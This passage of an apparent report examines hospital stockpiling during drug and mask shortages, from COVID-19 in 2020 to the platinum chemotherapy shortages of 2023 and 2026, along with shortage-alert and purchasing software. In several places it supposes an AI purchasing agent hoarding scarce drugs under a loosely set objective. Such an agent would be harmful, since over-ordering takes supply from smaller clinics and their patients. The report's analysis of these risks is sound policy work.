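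There is some evidence that the early buying hurt hospitals elsewhere. Press reports at the time blamed New York's shortages partly on hospitals in regions that the virus had barely reached. One hospital pharmacist told Park and colleagues about a conference room filled to the ceiling with medicines that the hospital turned out not to need. Sending them to a busier hospital would have been hard, because federal law requires documentation each time a drug changes ownership. The pharmacist on the research team calls such transfers virtually impossible. This difficulty makes a mistaken order more harmful than in the two-hospital example, where A could have lent B its spare vials.

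Suppliers were better able to correct the distribution. Stephen Schondelmeyer, a pharmacy professor, told CIDRAP that during the first wave, wholesalers and manufacturers shipped drugs from the Midwest to New York and New Jersey, and from the South to California and Washington. He warned that such transfers would not work if 30 or more states peaked together, because no region would have drugs to spare.

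By summer many hospitals had decided to hold more stock permanently, or at least until the next wave. Premier's *Why Almost Every U.S. Hospital Is Building Safety Stock* (2020) reports a June survey of nearly 90 health systems, in which 88% said they were building safety stocks of critical drugs. About half wanted at least a month's supply, and another quarter wanted at least two months'. Premier attributes this to the government's emergency stockpile running out in early April, which left hospitals feeling they were on their own. It also reports that orders for some drugs can rise by as much as 4,000% when cases surge.

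A month's supply bought in June, when the drug was available, is closer to a buffer stock than to hoarding, even if it is stored with vials bought in the March rush. But national sales of the COVID-19 drugs were 11% below normal in June, which is odd if hospitals were building stocks then. Many hospitals may have been keeping safety stock they already had from the spring, or the survey may have recorded plans that hospitals had not yet carried out.

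### Household buying in Sweden

Households stocked up on medicines too, and Sweden has unusually good data on when they did. *Patterns of prescription dispensation and over-the-counter medication sales in Sweden* (Karlsson, Nakitanda and colleagues, 2021) uses five years of weekly figures to predict what pharmacies would have dispensed in 2020 without the pandemic. It measures medicines in defined daily doses, a standard unit based on how much of a drug an adult typically takes in a day.

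In the week of March 11 to 17, pharmacies dispensed 46% more prescription medicine than predicted, or about five extra daily doses per person in the country. Over-the-counter sales were 96% above the prediction. Dispensing of asthma and related drugs more than doubled. New patients probably account for little of this, because few people would have had time to see a doctor and get a prescription, and visits to primary care were falling.

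On March 19, the Swedish Medical Products Agency recommended that pharmacies limit what they gave each customer. From April 1 it required them to dispense no more than 90 days' supply at a time, and only to people who had used two-thirds of their previous supply. Until then, someone willing to pay the full cost could collect everything on a prescription, often a year's worth.

The mandatory limits probably did not end the rush, because prescription dispensing had already dropped to 14% above the predicted level in the week of March 18 to 24 and was back to that level by the last week of March. The recommendation may have helped, since it came early in the week when buying fell most. But people who had just collected three months of pills had little reason to return, so the rush might have ended anyway. The limits could still have prevented a second rush.

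Sweden's rule, which ties what people can collect to what they have used, would not stop the hospital in the running example if it were applied to hospitals with the same numbers. An order of 600 vials is 60 days' use, which is under the 90-day limit, and the hospital would use two-thirds of its latest weekly delivery within five days. Ninety days is a reasonable supply for someone with high blood pressure, but the limit is too high to restrain a hospital buying from a depot that holds 12 days of stock for all its customers.

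### The contest for masks and gowns

Hospitals competed more openly for protective equipment. Between March 23 and 27, the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) telephoned administrators at 323 hospitals. *Hospital Experiences Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), its report on the calls, describes hospitals bidding for the same masks, gowns and gloves, with little idea of what the federal or state governments would send them. "We are all competing for the same items," one administrator said. Michigan Public (2020) quoted an official involved in the survey as saying that hospitals wanted the federal government to step in and coordinate.

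Much of this demand was for immediate use, unlike the drug purchases. One medical center had gone from using about 200 masks a day to using 2,000. Another hospital was using 307 a day for 23 patients with suspected COVID-19, partly because test results often took a week or more and staff had to wear full protection until a patient tested negative. A third expected its supplies to last three more days.

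Some distributors capped how much each hospital could order, which protected other customers. But one administrator said that even with no COVID-19 patients, the hospital was using equipment faster than the cap let it restock. One medical center needed 2,000 masks a day and would have received only 200 if a distributor had limited it to its past purchases. A cap based on past use works only while need stays near that level, and in an epidemic need grows fastest where the outbreak is worst.

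State governments were bidding as well. Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, compared the market for ventilators to an eBay auction in which 50 states, and then the federal emergency agency, bid against each other. Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, told President Trump in March that the state had lost three large orders of supplies to the federal government. A hospital in Boston could therefore be competing with hospitals in other states, its own state government and the federal government for the same shipment.

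Hospitals competed for drugs mostly with other hospitals, but almost anyone could buy and resell masks. Hospital administrators told the inspector general's staff about vendors who bought up supplies and resold them at higher prices. Desperate for masks, hospitals turned to online retailers, paint stores, autobody suppliers and beauty salons. One hospital found that some orders from new vendors never arrived, while others contained expired or incorrect products.

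Some supplies were wasted because of poor storage and distribution, not hoarding. One hospital received 2,300 N95 masks, which filter out fine particles, from a state reserve, but their elastic bands had rotted. Another received federal shipments of equipment that had expired in 2010. Half of the 1,000 masks sent to one health system were made for children, so its staff could not use them.

Supply later exceeded demand. Fastenal, an industrial supplier, expanded its supply of masks and respirators in early 2020, and by the third quarter it had $30 million of slow-moving inventory. Park and colleagues cite this to warn drug manufacturers against treating a burst of early orders as lasting demand.

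### Prices in the two markets

One hospital administrator told the inspector general's staff that the price of a mask had risen from 50 cents to $6. Several other hospitals also reported steep increases. A hospital using 2,000 masks a day would spend $12,000 a day on them at the higher price, instead of $1,000.

A price rise of this size restrains a buyer, at least in the newsvendor model. Suppose that being one mask short costs the hospital $50 and that it can't resell unused masks. At 50 cents a mask, it should hold enough to meet demand in 99% of cases (50/50.50). At $6, it should hold enough for 89% (50/56). If demand follows a bell curve, this cuts the reserve above average use by nearly half. The higher price restrains the hospital less if it expects masks to cost $10 next week, because buying now would save money.

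For medicines, by contrast, Park and colleagues found little evidence of price inflation. In the preprint, the estimated price change for the COVID-19 drugs, relative to the control drugs, is a statistically insignificant fall of about 1%. Among the main drug categories, only paralytics rose clearly in price, by around 12%. A 12% rise adds 36 cents to the price of a $3 vial. If a missing vial costs $300, that rise lowers the newsvendor target from 99.0% to 98.9%.

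Others reported sharper increases. Patients for Affordable Drugs (2020), a campaign group, counted 44 hospital drugs whose prices had gone up over six months, 20 of them essential in intensive care. An analysis of prices in many countries, published in Pharmaceutical Technology, found that the price of dexamethasone, a steroid that improves survival in severe COVID-19, had risen by 277% in the Netherlands. These findings are compatible with a flat average, because both sources list drugs or countries where prices rose, whereas the IQVIA study averaged over all the drugs it had selected, in one country.

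Why manufacturers held back from raising prices is less clear. Park and colleagues suspect that manufacturers feared looking like profiteers during intense public attention, and note that some states have laws against price gouging. The price caps in GPO contracts probably also mattered. These contracts can't stop a distributor of unlicensed goods from charging $6 for a mask, and it is much easier to become a mask dealer than a drug wholesaler.

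Stable prices helped hospitals' budgets but gave buyers almost no financial reason to order less. Higher prices would have been a crude remedy, since they ration by ability to pay. Many hospitals were short of money because they had cancelled their profitable operations. The administrator of one small hospital said, "There is no mothership to save us." At $6 a mask, a rich hospital in a region with few cases could still outbid a poor one in the middle of an outbreak.

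A purchasing agent that followed the newsvendor rule would trim its reserve of masks but leave its drug orders almost unchanged. Something other than price would have to limit those drug orders.

### The federal rule against hoarding

The United States had a law against hoarding. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to give the president control over scarce goods. Section 102 prohibits people from accumulating designated materials "in excess of the reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption" or for resale above prevailing market prices. Willful violations carry a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

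The rule applies only to goods that the government has designated as scarce or at risk of becoming scarce. On March 23, 2020, President Trump signed an executive order that let the HHS secretary make those designations for medical supplies. Two days later, HHS issued a list that included N95 and surgical masks, gowns, gloves and ventilators. The only medicines on it were chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, malaria drugs that some people then hoped would treat COVID-19. HHS did not list the sedatives and paralytics that hospitals were buying heavily, so hospitals could stockpile them without breaking the rule.

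The rule on masks applied to hospitals too, because the act's definition of a person covers companies, other organisations and even state governments. But the phrase "reasonable demands of business" gives a hospital an obvious defense. If a medical center's use had just risen tenfold, it would be hard to show that a three-month supply was unreasonable. The act sets no limit in days and doesn't require the buyer to consider anyone else's needs.

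Attorney General William Barr said at a White House briefing that the order was aimed at people who hoarded on an industrial scale to manipulate the market and make windfall profits. He said it was not aimed at consumers or at businesses stocking up for their own operations.

In April 2020, federal prosecutors charged a Long Island shopkeeper under the Defense Production Act with accumulating protective equipment and reselling it at inflated prices. In May they brought a similar case against a New York pharmacist over N95 masks. In the best-known seizure, FBI agents found about 192,000 N95 masks in Brooklyn. According to the Justice Department, the man who held them had sold about 1,000 masks and some other supplies to a New Jersey doctor for $12,000, a markup of roughly 700%. HHS paid him what it considered a fair pre-pandemic price for the seized supplies and sent them to health workers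 in New York and New Jersey. He was first charged with assaulting FBI agents and lying to them, not with hoarding.

Seizing those masks got them to people who needed them, which most of the other measures did not do. But 192,000 masks would last one medical center using 2,000 a day about three months, so they were a small part of what hospitals in the region needed. The rule also depended on someone noticing the hoard, which is easier when the owner is offering masks for sale than when a hospital has put them in its own storeroom.

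No federal agency had the power to decide who got medicines. Park and colleagues point out that the FDA could not even recommend, for example, that a children's cancer hospital get children's cancer drugs first. They propose giving the FDA that authority, or limiting orders of other essential medicines in the way wholesalers limit orders of opioids.

A purchasing agent could comply with the 2020 hoarding rule and still order the 600 vials. The government had not designated the chemotherapy drug, the hospital would eventually use the vials for its own patients, and no one would resell them. Even if the drug had been designated, a prosecutor would have to prove a willful violation, which could be difficult if the software chose the quantity and no one at the hospital reviewed it. "Reasonable demands" is also too vague for software to check an order against. The opioid allotments and the Swedish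 limits were blunt, but they set quantities that a program could apply before placing an order.

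## The platinum chemotherapy shortages of 2023 and 2026

The inspection notice in the running example is invented, but a similar event in late 2022 involved the drugs cisplatin and carboplatin. Both contain platinum, which damages the DNA of dividing cells. Cisplatin came on the market in 1978 and carboplatin, which has fewer side effects, in 1986. Greenwood reports that doctors prescribe them for up to 20% of cancer patients. In 2023, a dose of either cost less than $20.

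US hospitals and cancer clinics ran short of both drugs in 2023 and again in 2026. The 2023 shortage began with a factory shutdown. The 2026 shortage has no such obvious trigger, but early buying by hospitals that remembered 2023 may explain part of it. Reports of both shortages describe human buyers.

### The shutdown in India

On November 22, 2022, three FDA inspectors arrived at a plant near Ahmedabad owned by Intas Pharmaceuticals, which sells drugs in the United States through its subsidiary Accord Healthcare. They found hundreds of trash bags full of shredded documents in a garbage truck, according to KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics*. Over the next ten days, they uncovered what looked like a systematic effort to conceal quality problems. Intas then voluntarily stopped production.

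The plant probably supplied much less than half of US carboplatin, although KFF Health News says it supplied more than half of both carboplatin and cisplatin. IQVIA Institute's *Drug Shortages in the US* (2023), which draws on national sales data, puts Accord's market share at 53% for cisplatin and 22% for carboplatin. Michael Ganio, who follows shortages for the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), gave nearly the same figures in CancerNetwork's *Pharmacy Expert Details Causes of Carboplatin/Cisplatin Shortage in the U.S*.

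However, more cancer centers ran short of carboplatin than of cisplatin. Ganio's explanation is that carboplatin is probably the first drug doctors turn to when they can't get cisplatin. Suppose 100 patients a month need cisplatin and another 100 need carboplatin. If half the cisplatin and a fifth of the carboplatin disappear, and every patient who can't get cisplatin switches, then 150 patients need carboplatin and there is enough for 80, a fill rate of 53% even without hoarding.

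The loss took months to affect patients, partly because Intas kept releasing stock it had already made after extra testing. The FDA posted its inspection report in January 2023, announced a cisplatin shortage on February 10 and added carboplatin in April. The agency told KFF Health News that it does not list a drug until it confirms that supply is not meeting overall demand.

Soumi Saha of Premier, the group purchasing organization, said no manufacturer had a plan for this. In 2020 Congress had given the FDA the power to require contingency plans, but the agency had not yet issued the guidance it needed to enforce them. It improvised by letting Intas keep exporting cisplatin and several other scarce injectables despite the violations, PharmExec reported, and in June it authorized temporary imports of unapproved cisplatin from the Chinese company Qilu.

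### Premier's decision not to raise the alarm

Premier arranges drug purchases for more than 4,400 hospitals and health systems. By December 2022 it understood that the shutdown endangered the US supply of both drugs, but it did not immediately raise the alarm. "You don't want to create panic-buying or hoarding," Saha told KFF Health News, calling the decision a fine balance.

The fear was reasonable, because a warning to 4,400 organizations at once could have emptied the wholesalers' depots while Intas was still releasing its old stock. Wosińska makes the same objection to early-warning systems in general, arguing that they speed up the shortages they predict.

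But buyers could learn of the problem without a warning from Premier, because the FDA's inspection report was public from January, several weeks before the agency declared a shortage. A health system with staff to watch for such reports could have ordered extra cisplatin in the meantime, while a clinic that relied on official announcements would have ordered as usual. By holding back a general warning, Premier may therefore have preserved the advantage of the buyers who needed it least.

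A purchasing agent could check for new inspection reports every hour and identify which of its hospital's drugs came from the inspected plant. If many hospitals had such agents, a group purchasing organisation would gain little by keeping quiet about a public report.

### Which practices ran short

In June 2023, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of leading US cancer centers, reported that 93% of the 27 member centers it surveyed were short of carboplatin and 70% were short of cisplatin. Nearly every account of the crisis cited these figures, but a center that reports a shortage is not necessarily turning patients away.

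NCCN's *Drug Shortage Follow-Up Survey Results* (2023), collected that September, reports that 21 of 29 centers were still short of carboplatin and 17 were still short of cisplatin. Even so, 20 of the 21 centers short of carboplatin could treat every current carboplatin patient on the intended dose and schedule, and 15 of the 17 short of cisplatin could do the same for their cisplatin patients. One respondent had received less than usual but had always had ample stock. Another compared the situation to living "paycheck to paycheck" because the center never knew whether its back orders would arrive.

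Suppliers had given only 38% of the centers short of carboplatin any indication of when it would be readily available. That uncertainty gave buyers a reason to keep ordering heavily even as supply recovered.

Smaller practices had a harder time. Bonny Moore, an oncologist in Fredericksburg, Virginia, told KFF Health News that in the week of May 16 her practice gave some uterine cancer patients 60% of the optimal carboplatin dose. A small shipment the next week let it raise the dose to 80%. Patients whose cancer had come back got their usual drug combinations without the carboplatin. On June 2 Moore and her colleagues watched their distributor's website for new stock, but none appeared. Ten days later they were still giving 80% doses. Stephen Divers, an oncologist in Hot Springs, Arkansas, had to delay or change treatment for many patients.

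Julie Gralow, chief medical officer of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), said in BioSpace's *Life-Threatening Consequences Loom as Cancer Drug Shortages Grip the US* that the shortage first hit mainly smaller centers, then spread well beyond them.

### How large systems kept their supply

Wosińska told the Senate committee, drawing on reporting by the news outlet STAT, that large health systems got through the 2023 shortages easily. They used their purchasing power, software and relationships with suppliers to build up stock before the official notice, and they could move vials among their own sites. Small independent clinics lacked these advantages, and suppliers' allocation systems favored customers with a history of bulk orders. Many clinics rationed care, postponed treatment or sent patients to distant centers.

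History-based allocation divides scarce supply in proportion to past purchases. If supply falls to 60% of normal, every customer should get 60% of its usual amount, so it isn't obvious why this method should hurt small buyers.

Suppose a health system normally buys 900 vials a month and a clinic buys 100, but their wholesaler now has only 600 a month to divide. The system gets 540 and the clinic gets 60. The system had read the inspection report and bought an extra 900 vials before the limits began, so it can draw 360 a month from that reserve and treat everyone for two and a half months. The clinic is 40 vials short in the first month.

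The early order can also increase the system's allocation. If the wholesaler sets shares by average purchases over the last three months, and the extra 900 vials fall within that period, the system's average is 1,200 a month instead of 900. Its share of the 600 vials rises to 554 and the clinic's falls to 46. To prevent this, the wholesaler could base shares on purchases from an earlier period or on the number of vials patients received.

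Small clinics can run short even when the shares are fair. A clinic with ten carboplatin patients needs 20% more of the drug if two new patients arrive, and no one can predict those arrivals from last year's purchases. In a system with a thousand patients, such variations mostly cancel out. A clinic that used to buy from Accord may also have no purchase history with Pfizer, which matters if each manufacturer limits sales based on its own records.

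Some independent practices get help from a larger organization, such as the US Oncology Network, which works with the wholesaler McKesson and includes many community practices. OncLive's *2023 Chemotherapy Shortages Drove Altered Treatment Plans, Persistent Cost Increases* (2024) describes the Fair Share program, which divides scarce drugs among oncology practices by historical use and tries to discourage reactive buying. The program covered cisplatin from February to October 2023 and carboplatin from April 2023 to January 2024.

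The network's use of cisplatin in head and neck cancer did not change for about three months after the FDA announcement. In an interview for AJMC's *The High Cost of Shortages of Low-Cost Chemotherapy* (2024), Jody Garey, a McKesson pharmacist who studied the data, credits this to managing supply before the shortage became official. Garey doesn't specify how much of that was conserving stock and how much was buying early. The network's practices probably benefited from both.

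Most of the evidence that large providers coped better than small ones comes from interviews and press reports, though the IQVIA Institute also reached this conclusion about larger, better-resourced purchasers. However, in a preliminary analysis, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found no disproportionate change in platinum prescribing at community practices compared with academic centers. Because a community practice may belong to a network with its own wholesaler, this comparison is weak evidence about small independent clinics.

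### What happened to patients

*Real-world impact of the platinum chemotherapy shortage on US patients* (Reibel, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents the Pennsylvania team's full results. The study covers 11,797 adults with advanced solid cancers who began their first treatment in the year before or after February 10, 2023. The researchers expected these patients to be the most affected because doctors were reserving platinum drugs for people they could cure.

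Over the whole shortage year, the share of patients who received a platinum drug was 2.7 percentage points lower than in the year before (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.4). In June 2023, the worst month, the share was 57.8%, compared with 72.9% in June 2022. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of the two groups, was 1.00 (confidence interval 0.94 to 1.07). Half the patients had been followed for less than 7.6 months.

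According to *Generic platinum chemotherapy shortages did not increase deaths* (Raeke, 2024), the university's own account, the researchers calculate that the 2.7 points represent 137 patients in the study who did not receive the expected platinum drug, and about 1,000 nationwide. They suggest that survival held up because the patients got effective alternatives, such as drugs that help the immune system attack the tumor. The lead author, Jacob Reibel, said the shortage had affected fewer patients than the team had feared.

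The survival result can't show that losing platinum was harmless to the patients who lost it. They were only 2.7% of the group, so if losing platinum had doubled their death rate, the whole group's death rate would have risen by 2.7%. That gives a hazard ratio of about 1.03, well inside the confidence interval. For the ratio to reach 1.07, losing platinum would have to make death about 3.6 times as likely at any given time. The study is good evidence against a large rise in deaths among all patients with advanced cancer, but it could easily have missed serious harm to the 137 who lost platinum.

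Other effects, such as reduced doses, would not appear in the prescribing figures. A patient in Fredericksburg who got 60% of the usual carboplatin dose still received a platinum drug. The average also combines cancers that have good substitutes for platinum drugs with cancers that don't. Flatiron Health, which compiles cancer patients' records, describes an analysis of seven cancer types that found platinum use declined significantly in metastatic non-small cell lung cancer and endometrial cancer.

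The biggest omission is patients with curable cancer. Garey's team studied head and neck cancer because most early-stage patients can be cured and their treatment relies heavily on cisplatin. Across the network's practices, cisplatin use in these cancers fell by 15% between February and August 2023, and by 60% in June and July. Most of the treatment changes affected patients whom doctors were trying to cure, even though the network's guidelines reserved cisplatin for them. Among curative regimens, use increased most for carboplatin with paclitaxel, which had a weaker recommendation in the NCCN guidelines. The study did not measure survival, and Reibel told Greenwood that the long-term effects still need study, even for the patients his own team followed.

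Substitutes could also be expensive. Cisplatin cost $18 a dose. Some patients instead received cetuximab, which has no generic version and costs $2,607. A Medicare patient without secondary coverage would pay $521.40 of that, compared with $3.60 for cisplatin. Switching drugs mid-treatment is not standard care, so everyone who started cetuximab during the shortage stayed on it after cisplatin returned.

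Under the newsvendor rule, a hospital that would otherwise pay $2,607 for a substitute should buy another $18 dose if there is more than a 0.7% chance that a patient will need it. In practice, an insurer would pay much of the difference, which weakens the hospital's financial motive but not its medical one.

### Lost production and extra buying in 2023

The 2023 shortage began when a plant that supplied half the cisplatin market stopped production, not because of buyers. Patients switching to carboplatin could have created a shortage of that drug too, even if every hospital had ordered only what it needed.

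But buyers probably made the shortage worse by stockpiling. The IQVIA Institute found that other manufacturers largely replaced the volume Accord had lost. It also says that supply to providers tends to rise steeply after a drug shortage is announced, which it attributes to stockpiling. If buyers were receiving roughly the usual number of vials in mid-2023 while doctors gave platinum to fewer patients with advanced cancer, some vials were probably accumulating on shelves.

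The same data have other possible explanations. The institute's charts show three-month averages and end in June 2023, so they may not show a few weeks of severe scarcity. Fresenius Kabi and Pfizer told KFF Health News that they had raised carboplatin output since March, but not enough to end the shortage. Some of the missing vials may have gone to patients with curable cancers, or to hospitals rebuilding stocks that had fallen too low. As in 2020, no one can say how much of the shortage was due to hoarding without records of each hospital's stock.

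### The return of the shortage in 2026

The FDA declared the cisplatin shortage over at the end of June 2024. Carboplatin stayed on its shortage list, although prescribing had returned to normal. Supplies of both drugs tightened again in spring 2026.

In June, hospitals received about 66% of the cisplatin they ordered, according to Premier's *The Warning Signs of a Drug Shortage are Already in the Data* (2026). Premier considers anything below 80% a danger zone. (Having kept quiet in December 2022, it now publishes such figures as an early warning.)

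In Axios' *Cancer centers ration chemo amid new shortages*, published in July, Ganio said that soaring platinum prices seemed to have set off panic buying by some purchasers, who were building larger inventories than usual to avoid a repeat of 2023. He expected supplies of the platinum drugs to improve within a month, with some spot shortages.

Ganio is well placed to judge, but this is an expert's impression, and the fill rate can't confirm it. A rate of 66% could mean that suppliers shipped a third less than normal while orders stayed the same, or that they shipped the normal amount while orders rose by 52%. A 15% fall in shipments and a 29% rise in orders would give the same rate. Premier tracks both orders and shipments, so it could tell these cases apart, but it published only the ratio.

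Manufacturers' explanations are ambiguous too. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 cancer drugs in shortage* (2026) lists what each company told ASHP in July. Fosun Pharma had put its cisplatin on allocation "due to increased demand". That increase could have come from hospitals hoarding, or from hospitals replacing supplies from Sagent and WG Critical Care, which had some cisplatin vials on back order.

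Greenwood also reports that the war in Iran had made it hard for some makers of cisplatin and carboplatin to get ingredients. Bhardwaj's *Shortage of Cisplatin and Carboplatin Threatens Cancer Care* (2026) reports that doctors at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi blamed a global scarcity of platinum-based materials for the same shortage in India, which American pharmacists' memories of 2023 can't easily explain.

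Rising ingredient costs can also contribute to panic buying. Rigid pricing rules make it hard for generic manufacturers to recover a jump in costs, so a buyer who sees platinum prices rise sharply can reasonably expect some manufacturers to cut production. Ordering early is a sensible response to that risk, but it leaves less for other buyers.

A purchasing agent might react even more strongly. An agent that learned from past shortages would find that health systems that bought early in 2023 kept treating their patients. If its records contained only its own hospital's results, they would not include the clinics that ran out.

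### Ifosfamide as a comparison

Ifosfamide was also in short supply at the time, but for a much clearer reason. It contains no platinum, and doctors use it in curative treatment for testicular cancer and sarcoma. The FDA declared the shortage on June 12, 2026, and attributed it to manufacturing compliance problems at Baxter, a leading supplier, and higher demand at Fresenius Kabi and Hikma. By early August, all four of Baxter's ifosfamide products were unavailable, according to OncLive's *ASCO Issues Warning Regarding Ifosfamide Shortage for Cancer Care* (2026). Premier's members received about 37% of what they ordered in May and even less in June.

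If panic buying caused most of the cisplatin shortage, the shortage should have eased once hospitals had stocked up, while ifosfamide should have stayed scarce until Baxter recovered. Ganio predicted this difference and expected the ifosfamide shortage to last six months to a year. *Cancer Drug Shortages Persist Into Fourth Year, NCCN Data Show* (Caffrey, 2026) reports the results of NCCN's next surveys, which came in late August, about two months after the June fill rates.

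| | Cisplatin | Carboplatin | Ifosfamide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier fill rate | About 66% in June | Not published | About 37% in May, lower in June |
| Products in short supply, late July | 6, with 9 others available | 18 | 7 |
| NCCN centers reporting a shortage, late August | 16% | 71% | 94% |

Cisplatin and ifosfamide behaved roughly as Ganio expected. This supports his account but doesn't prove it, because a new supply of platinum ingredients would also have helped cisplatin recover. The fill rates and the surveys also measure different things, and a large center can report no shortage while small practices still have one.

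The carboplatin shortage did not go as he expected. In late August, 71% of the centers were short of the drug, almost the same as the 72% in September 2023. Several manufacturers had production problems or had left the market. Apotex discontinued its carboplatin early in 2026. Accord had dropped its two smallest vial sizes and could not say when the larger ones would return. Pfizer had four sizes on back order, and Fresenius Kabi had moved the expected release of its largest vial from mid-July to late November or early December. Hoarding may have added to this shortage but seems unlikely to have been the main cause.

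Buyers had strong reasons to over-order even in the ifosfamide shortage, which involved an obvious factory failure. Ifosfamide has no direct substitute, so running out of it may harm a patient more than running out of cisplatin would. ASCO warned on August 25 that some practices had less than a few weeks' supply. Each hospital's purchasing agent would therefore put a higher value on an extra vial of ifosfamide. Factory failures often provoke panic buying, so both can contribute to the same shortage.

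In the late-August surveys, 61% of centers could treat all patients on the intended dose and schedule only by taking special measures, 32% had not needed to change care, and 7% could not keep everyone on the intended dose. Among centers taking special measures, 79% were reducing waste, such as by pooling leftovers from partly used vials, and 32% were adjusting doses or the time between treatments within acceptable ranges. Nearly all centers were coping, but they are large institutions, and 71% have a committee that manages shortages. 77% knew of shortages at community practices in their region.

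### Supply at the end of 2026

AJMC reported that total US drug shortages rose for the third quarter in a row, to 227 in the second quarter of 2026. This was still well below the record of 323 in early 2024. Cancer drug supplies did not recover over the summer. In October, Jeffries reported that ASHP was still blaming both lost production at Pfizer and higher demand.

Baxter expected its ifosfamide to return in September and October 2026, and the FDA planned to allow temporary imports. Pfizer had promised most of its carboplatin sizes by December, but its smallest vials not until March 2027. These dates were uncertain because manufacturers had already postponed several of them. By Ganio's estimate, the ifosfamide shortage would last into at least January 2027.

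The shortages still affected how doctors discussed lung cancer in late 2026. AJMC's *Drug Shortages Force More Toxic Treatment Swaps in Lung Cancer* (December 2, 2026) features an interview with Wade Iams of Tennessee Oncology about the cisplatin and carboplatin shortages.

Buyers may soon have another reason to order early. In July 2026 the Trump administration announced that imported generic drugs, which currently face no tariff, will be taxed at 100% in 2028 and 200% in 2029. Every hospital therefore has the same deadline for avoiding the tariff. A hospital that buys extra cisplatin in 2027 for this reason would be building a buffer stock if the drug is plentiful by then, but may be hoarding if it is still scarce.

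## Shortage alerts and purchasing software in hospital pharmacies

Several companies sell software that looks for signs of a coming shortage and alerts the pharmacy, so hospitals that want to buy early no longer depend on a pharmacist happening to see an inspection report. Other products send routine orders to wholesalers. These are the existing products most similar to a purchasing agent, although staff generally still decide how much of a scarce drug to buy.

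### What the software monitors

The simplest tools compare what a hospital buys with public lists of scarce drugs. HIT Consultant (2024) describes dashboards that match purchase histories with the FDA and ASHP lists, then search wholesalers' catalogs for substitutes. But public lists can be slow. The FDA declared the 2023 cisplatin shortage 11 weeks after its inspectors arrived at the Intas plant.

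Predictive products, such as Bluesight's ShortageCheck, are meant to warn of shortages sooner. Rosenberg explains in *How AI Can Predict and Prevent Medication Shortages* that such systems track past use, seasonal illness and outbreaks, along with production volumes, failed batches, inspections and shipping delays. They also use wholesalers' fill rates, back orders and prices. Hunsicker describes a rival product from SureCost in *From Reactive to Governed*. Its model learns from the purchases of more than 1,600 pharmacy customers and rates each manufacturer's package separately, so a buyer can see when one company's capsules are at risk and another's are not.

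Fill rates are an unreliable warning sign because a surge in orders lowers them even when production is normal. Software that treats the drop as further evidence of a shortage may alert more hospitals, whose orders then lower the rate again.

### How early it warns

In *Five Ways Health Systems are Staying Ahead of Drug Shortages* (2026), Premier claims an "early detection rate" of 85% and an average lead time of 156 days for its CognitiveRx platform. Bluesight claims an average lead time of about 42 days and up to 90. SureCost claims it often detects problems up to two months before the FDA acknowledges a shortage.

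All of these figures come from the sellers. In a presentation posted by the FDA, Premier (2023) gave one example that outsiders can check against public dates, though a company naturally picks an example in which its model did well. Premier's model signaled trouble with oxytocin, a drug used in childbirth, on May 17, 2022. ASHP listed the shortage 119 days later, and the FDA listed it ten days after that.

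A detection rate also doesn't measure how often the software warns of shortages that never come. Suppose 40 of 1,000 drugs will run short in the next six months. Software that detects 85% of them gives 34 correct warnings. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 960 drugs, it gives 96 false warnings, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings are wrong.

A pharmacist might start ignoring such a system, but a purchasing agent that followed the newsvendor rule could have good reason to stock up on all 130 drugs. At the costs in the running example, the rule is to buy an extra vial if there is at least a 1% chance of needing it, and each alert here has a 26% chance of being right.

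### Who places the order

Most of these products leave the purchasing to a person. The dashboards that HIT Consultant describes let staff "point and click" to order a substitute. SureCost lets each organization decide how certain a prediction must be before staff act on it. When a disruption is less certain and will probably be short, Hunsicker suggests placing "a modest buffer order" and waiting. He warns that imprecise alerts lead teams to stockpile unnecessarily.

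Routine ordering is already more automatic. According to Slashdot's *Swisslog Healthcare Pharmacy Manager Description*, one hospital product proposes daily orders from current stock levels, generates the purchase orders and submits them automatically. Epic's *Ancillary Systems* lists electronic connections between the company's pharmacy inventory software and suppliers including the three big US wholesalers, McKesson, Cardinal Health and Cencora.

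Some vendors want to connect shortage warnings to purchase orders. In *The Future of Pharmacy Procurement*, Bluesight's Lauren Forni (2026) argues for feeding shortage predictions directly into the procurement workflow, partly to avoid choosing a cheap drug that is about to become unavailable. Bluesight is also designing a product called Prism to link purchasing, inventory and shortage data and act on them, but its worked example is a compliance audit. TraceLink, which runs software networks for supply chains, offers agents that approve or decline purchase orders among manufacturers, wholesalers and dispensers. Business users set the agents' objectives and rules in ordinary language. A user could easily write an objective such as "never run out of carboplatin", which would be dangerous without a limit on purchases.

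Hospitals have moved more cautiously than the vendors. In Bluesight's 2026 survey, 48.5% of hospital pharmacy leaders used AI, most commonly to write messages and presentations. McKinsey's *Powering up procurement* reports that, among more than 100 supply chain leaders surveyed at US health systems, 58% thought the most helpful generative AI would be tools that assist a person or follow rules with little autonomy, while 42% chose more independent agents. According to Pharmacy Times' *Building the Autonomous Pharmacy* (2026), most health systems are still at limited or intermediate stages of automation. Advocate Health uses autonomous agents in its inpatient pharmacies, but HLTH (2026) reports that they summarize patients' records for pharmacists checking medication orders.

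### Who can afford it

Wosińska lists cost, technical complexity and the need for specialized staff as obstacles for small clinics. Forni agrees that the institutions most at risk tend to be the least equipped. A clinic can sign up for free email alerts from ASHP and the FDA, but these usually arrive after a large hospital system's software has reacted.

Group purchasing organisations could narrow the gap between large and small hospitals by sharing their tools with members. Healthcare Business Today's *How GPOs are Reshaping Hospital Supply Chains Using AI* argues that this helps smaller hospitals in particular. But a small hospital that gets an alert at the same time as a large one still has less money to spend on extra stock.

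A hospital can also react quickly without buying AI. In July 2023, during the platinum drug shortage, a pharmacist at Ohio State University's medical center spoke in a webinar held by an association of cancer centers, transcribed as ACCC's *Critical Conversations* (2023). The pharmacist said the center used no AI to predict shortages because its purchasing staff were diligent and often spotted them first. The software may add little at a large hospital with such staff, but it would add more at one where nobody has time to look for shortages.

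Access to data may matter as much as money. Okafor (2026) argues in *Can AI Help Predict Drug Shortages?* that public data can help identify drugs at risk, but that hospitals' inventory and purchasing data would make the warnings more useful. Vendors and large health systems hold most of that private data, so a free tool built on public records would probably warn later than their own tools.

### Hoarding by human buyers

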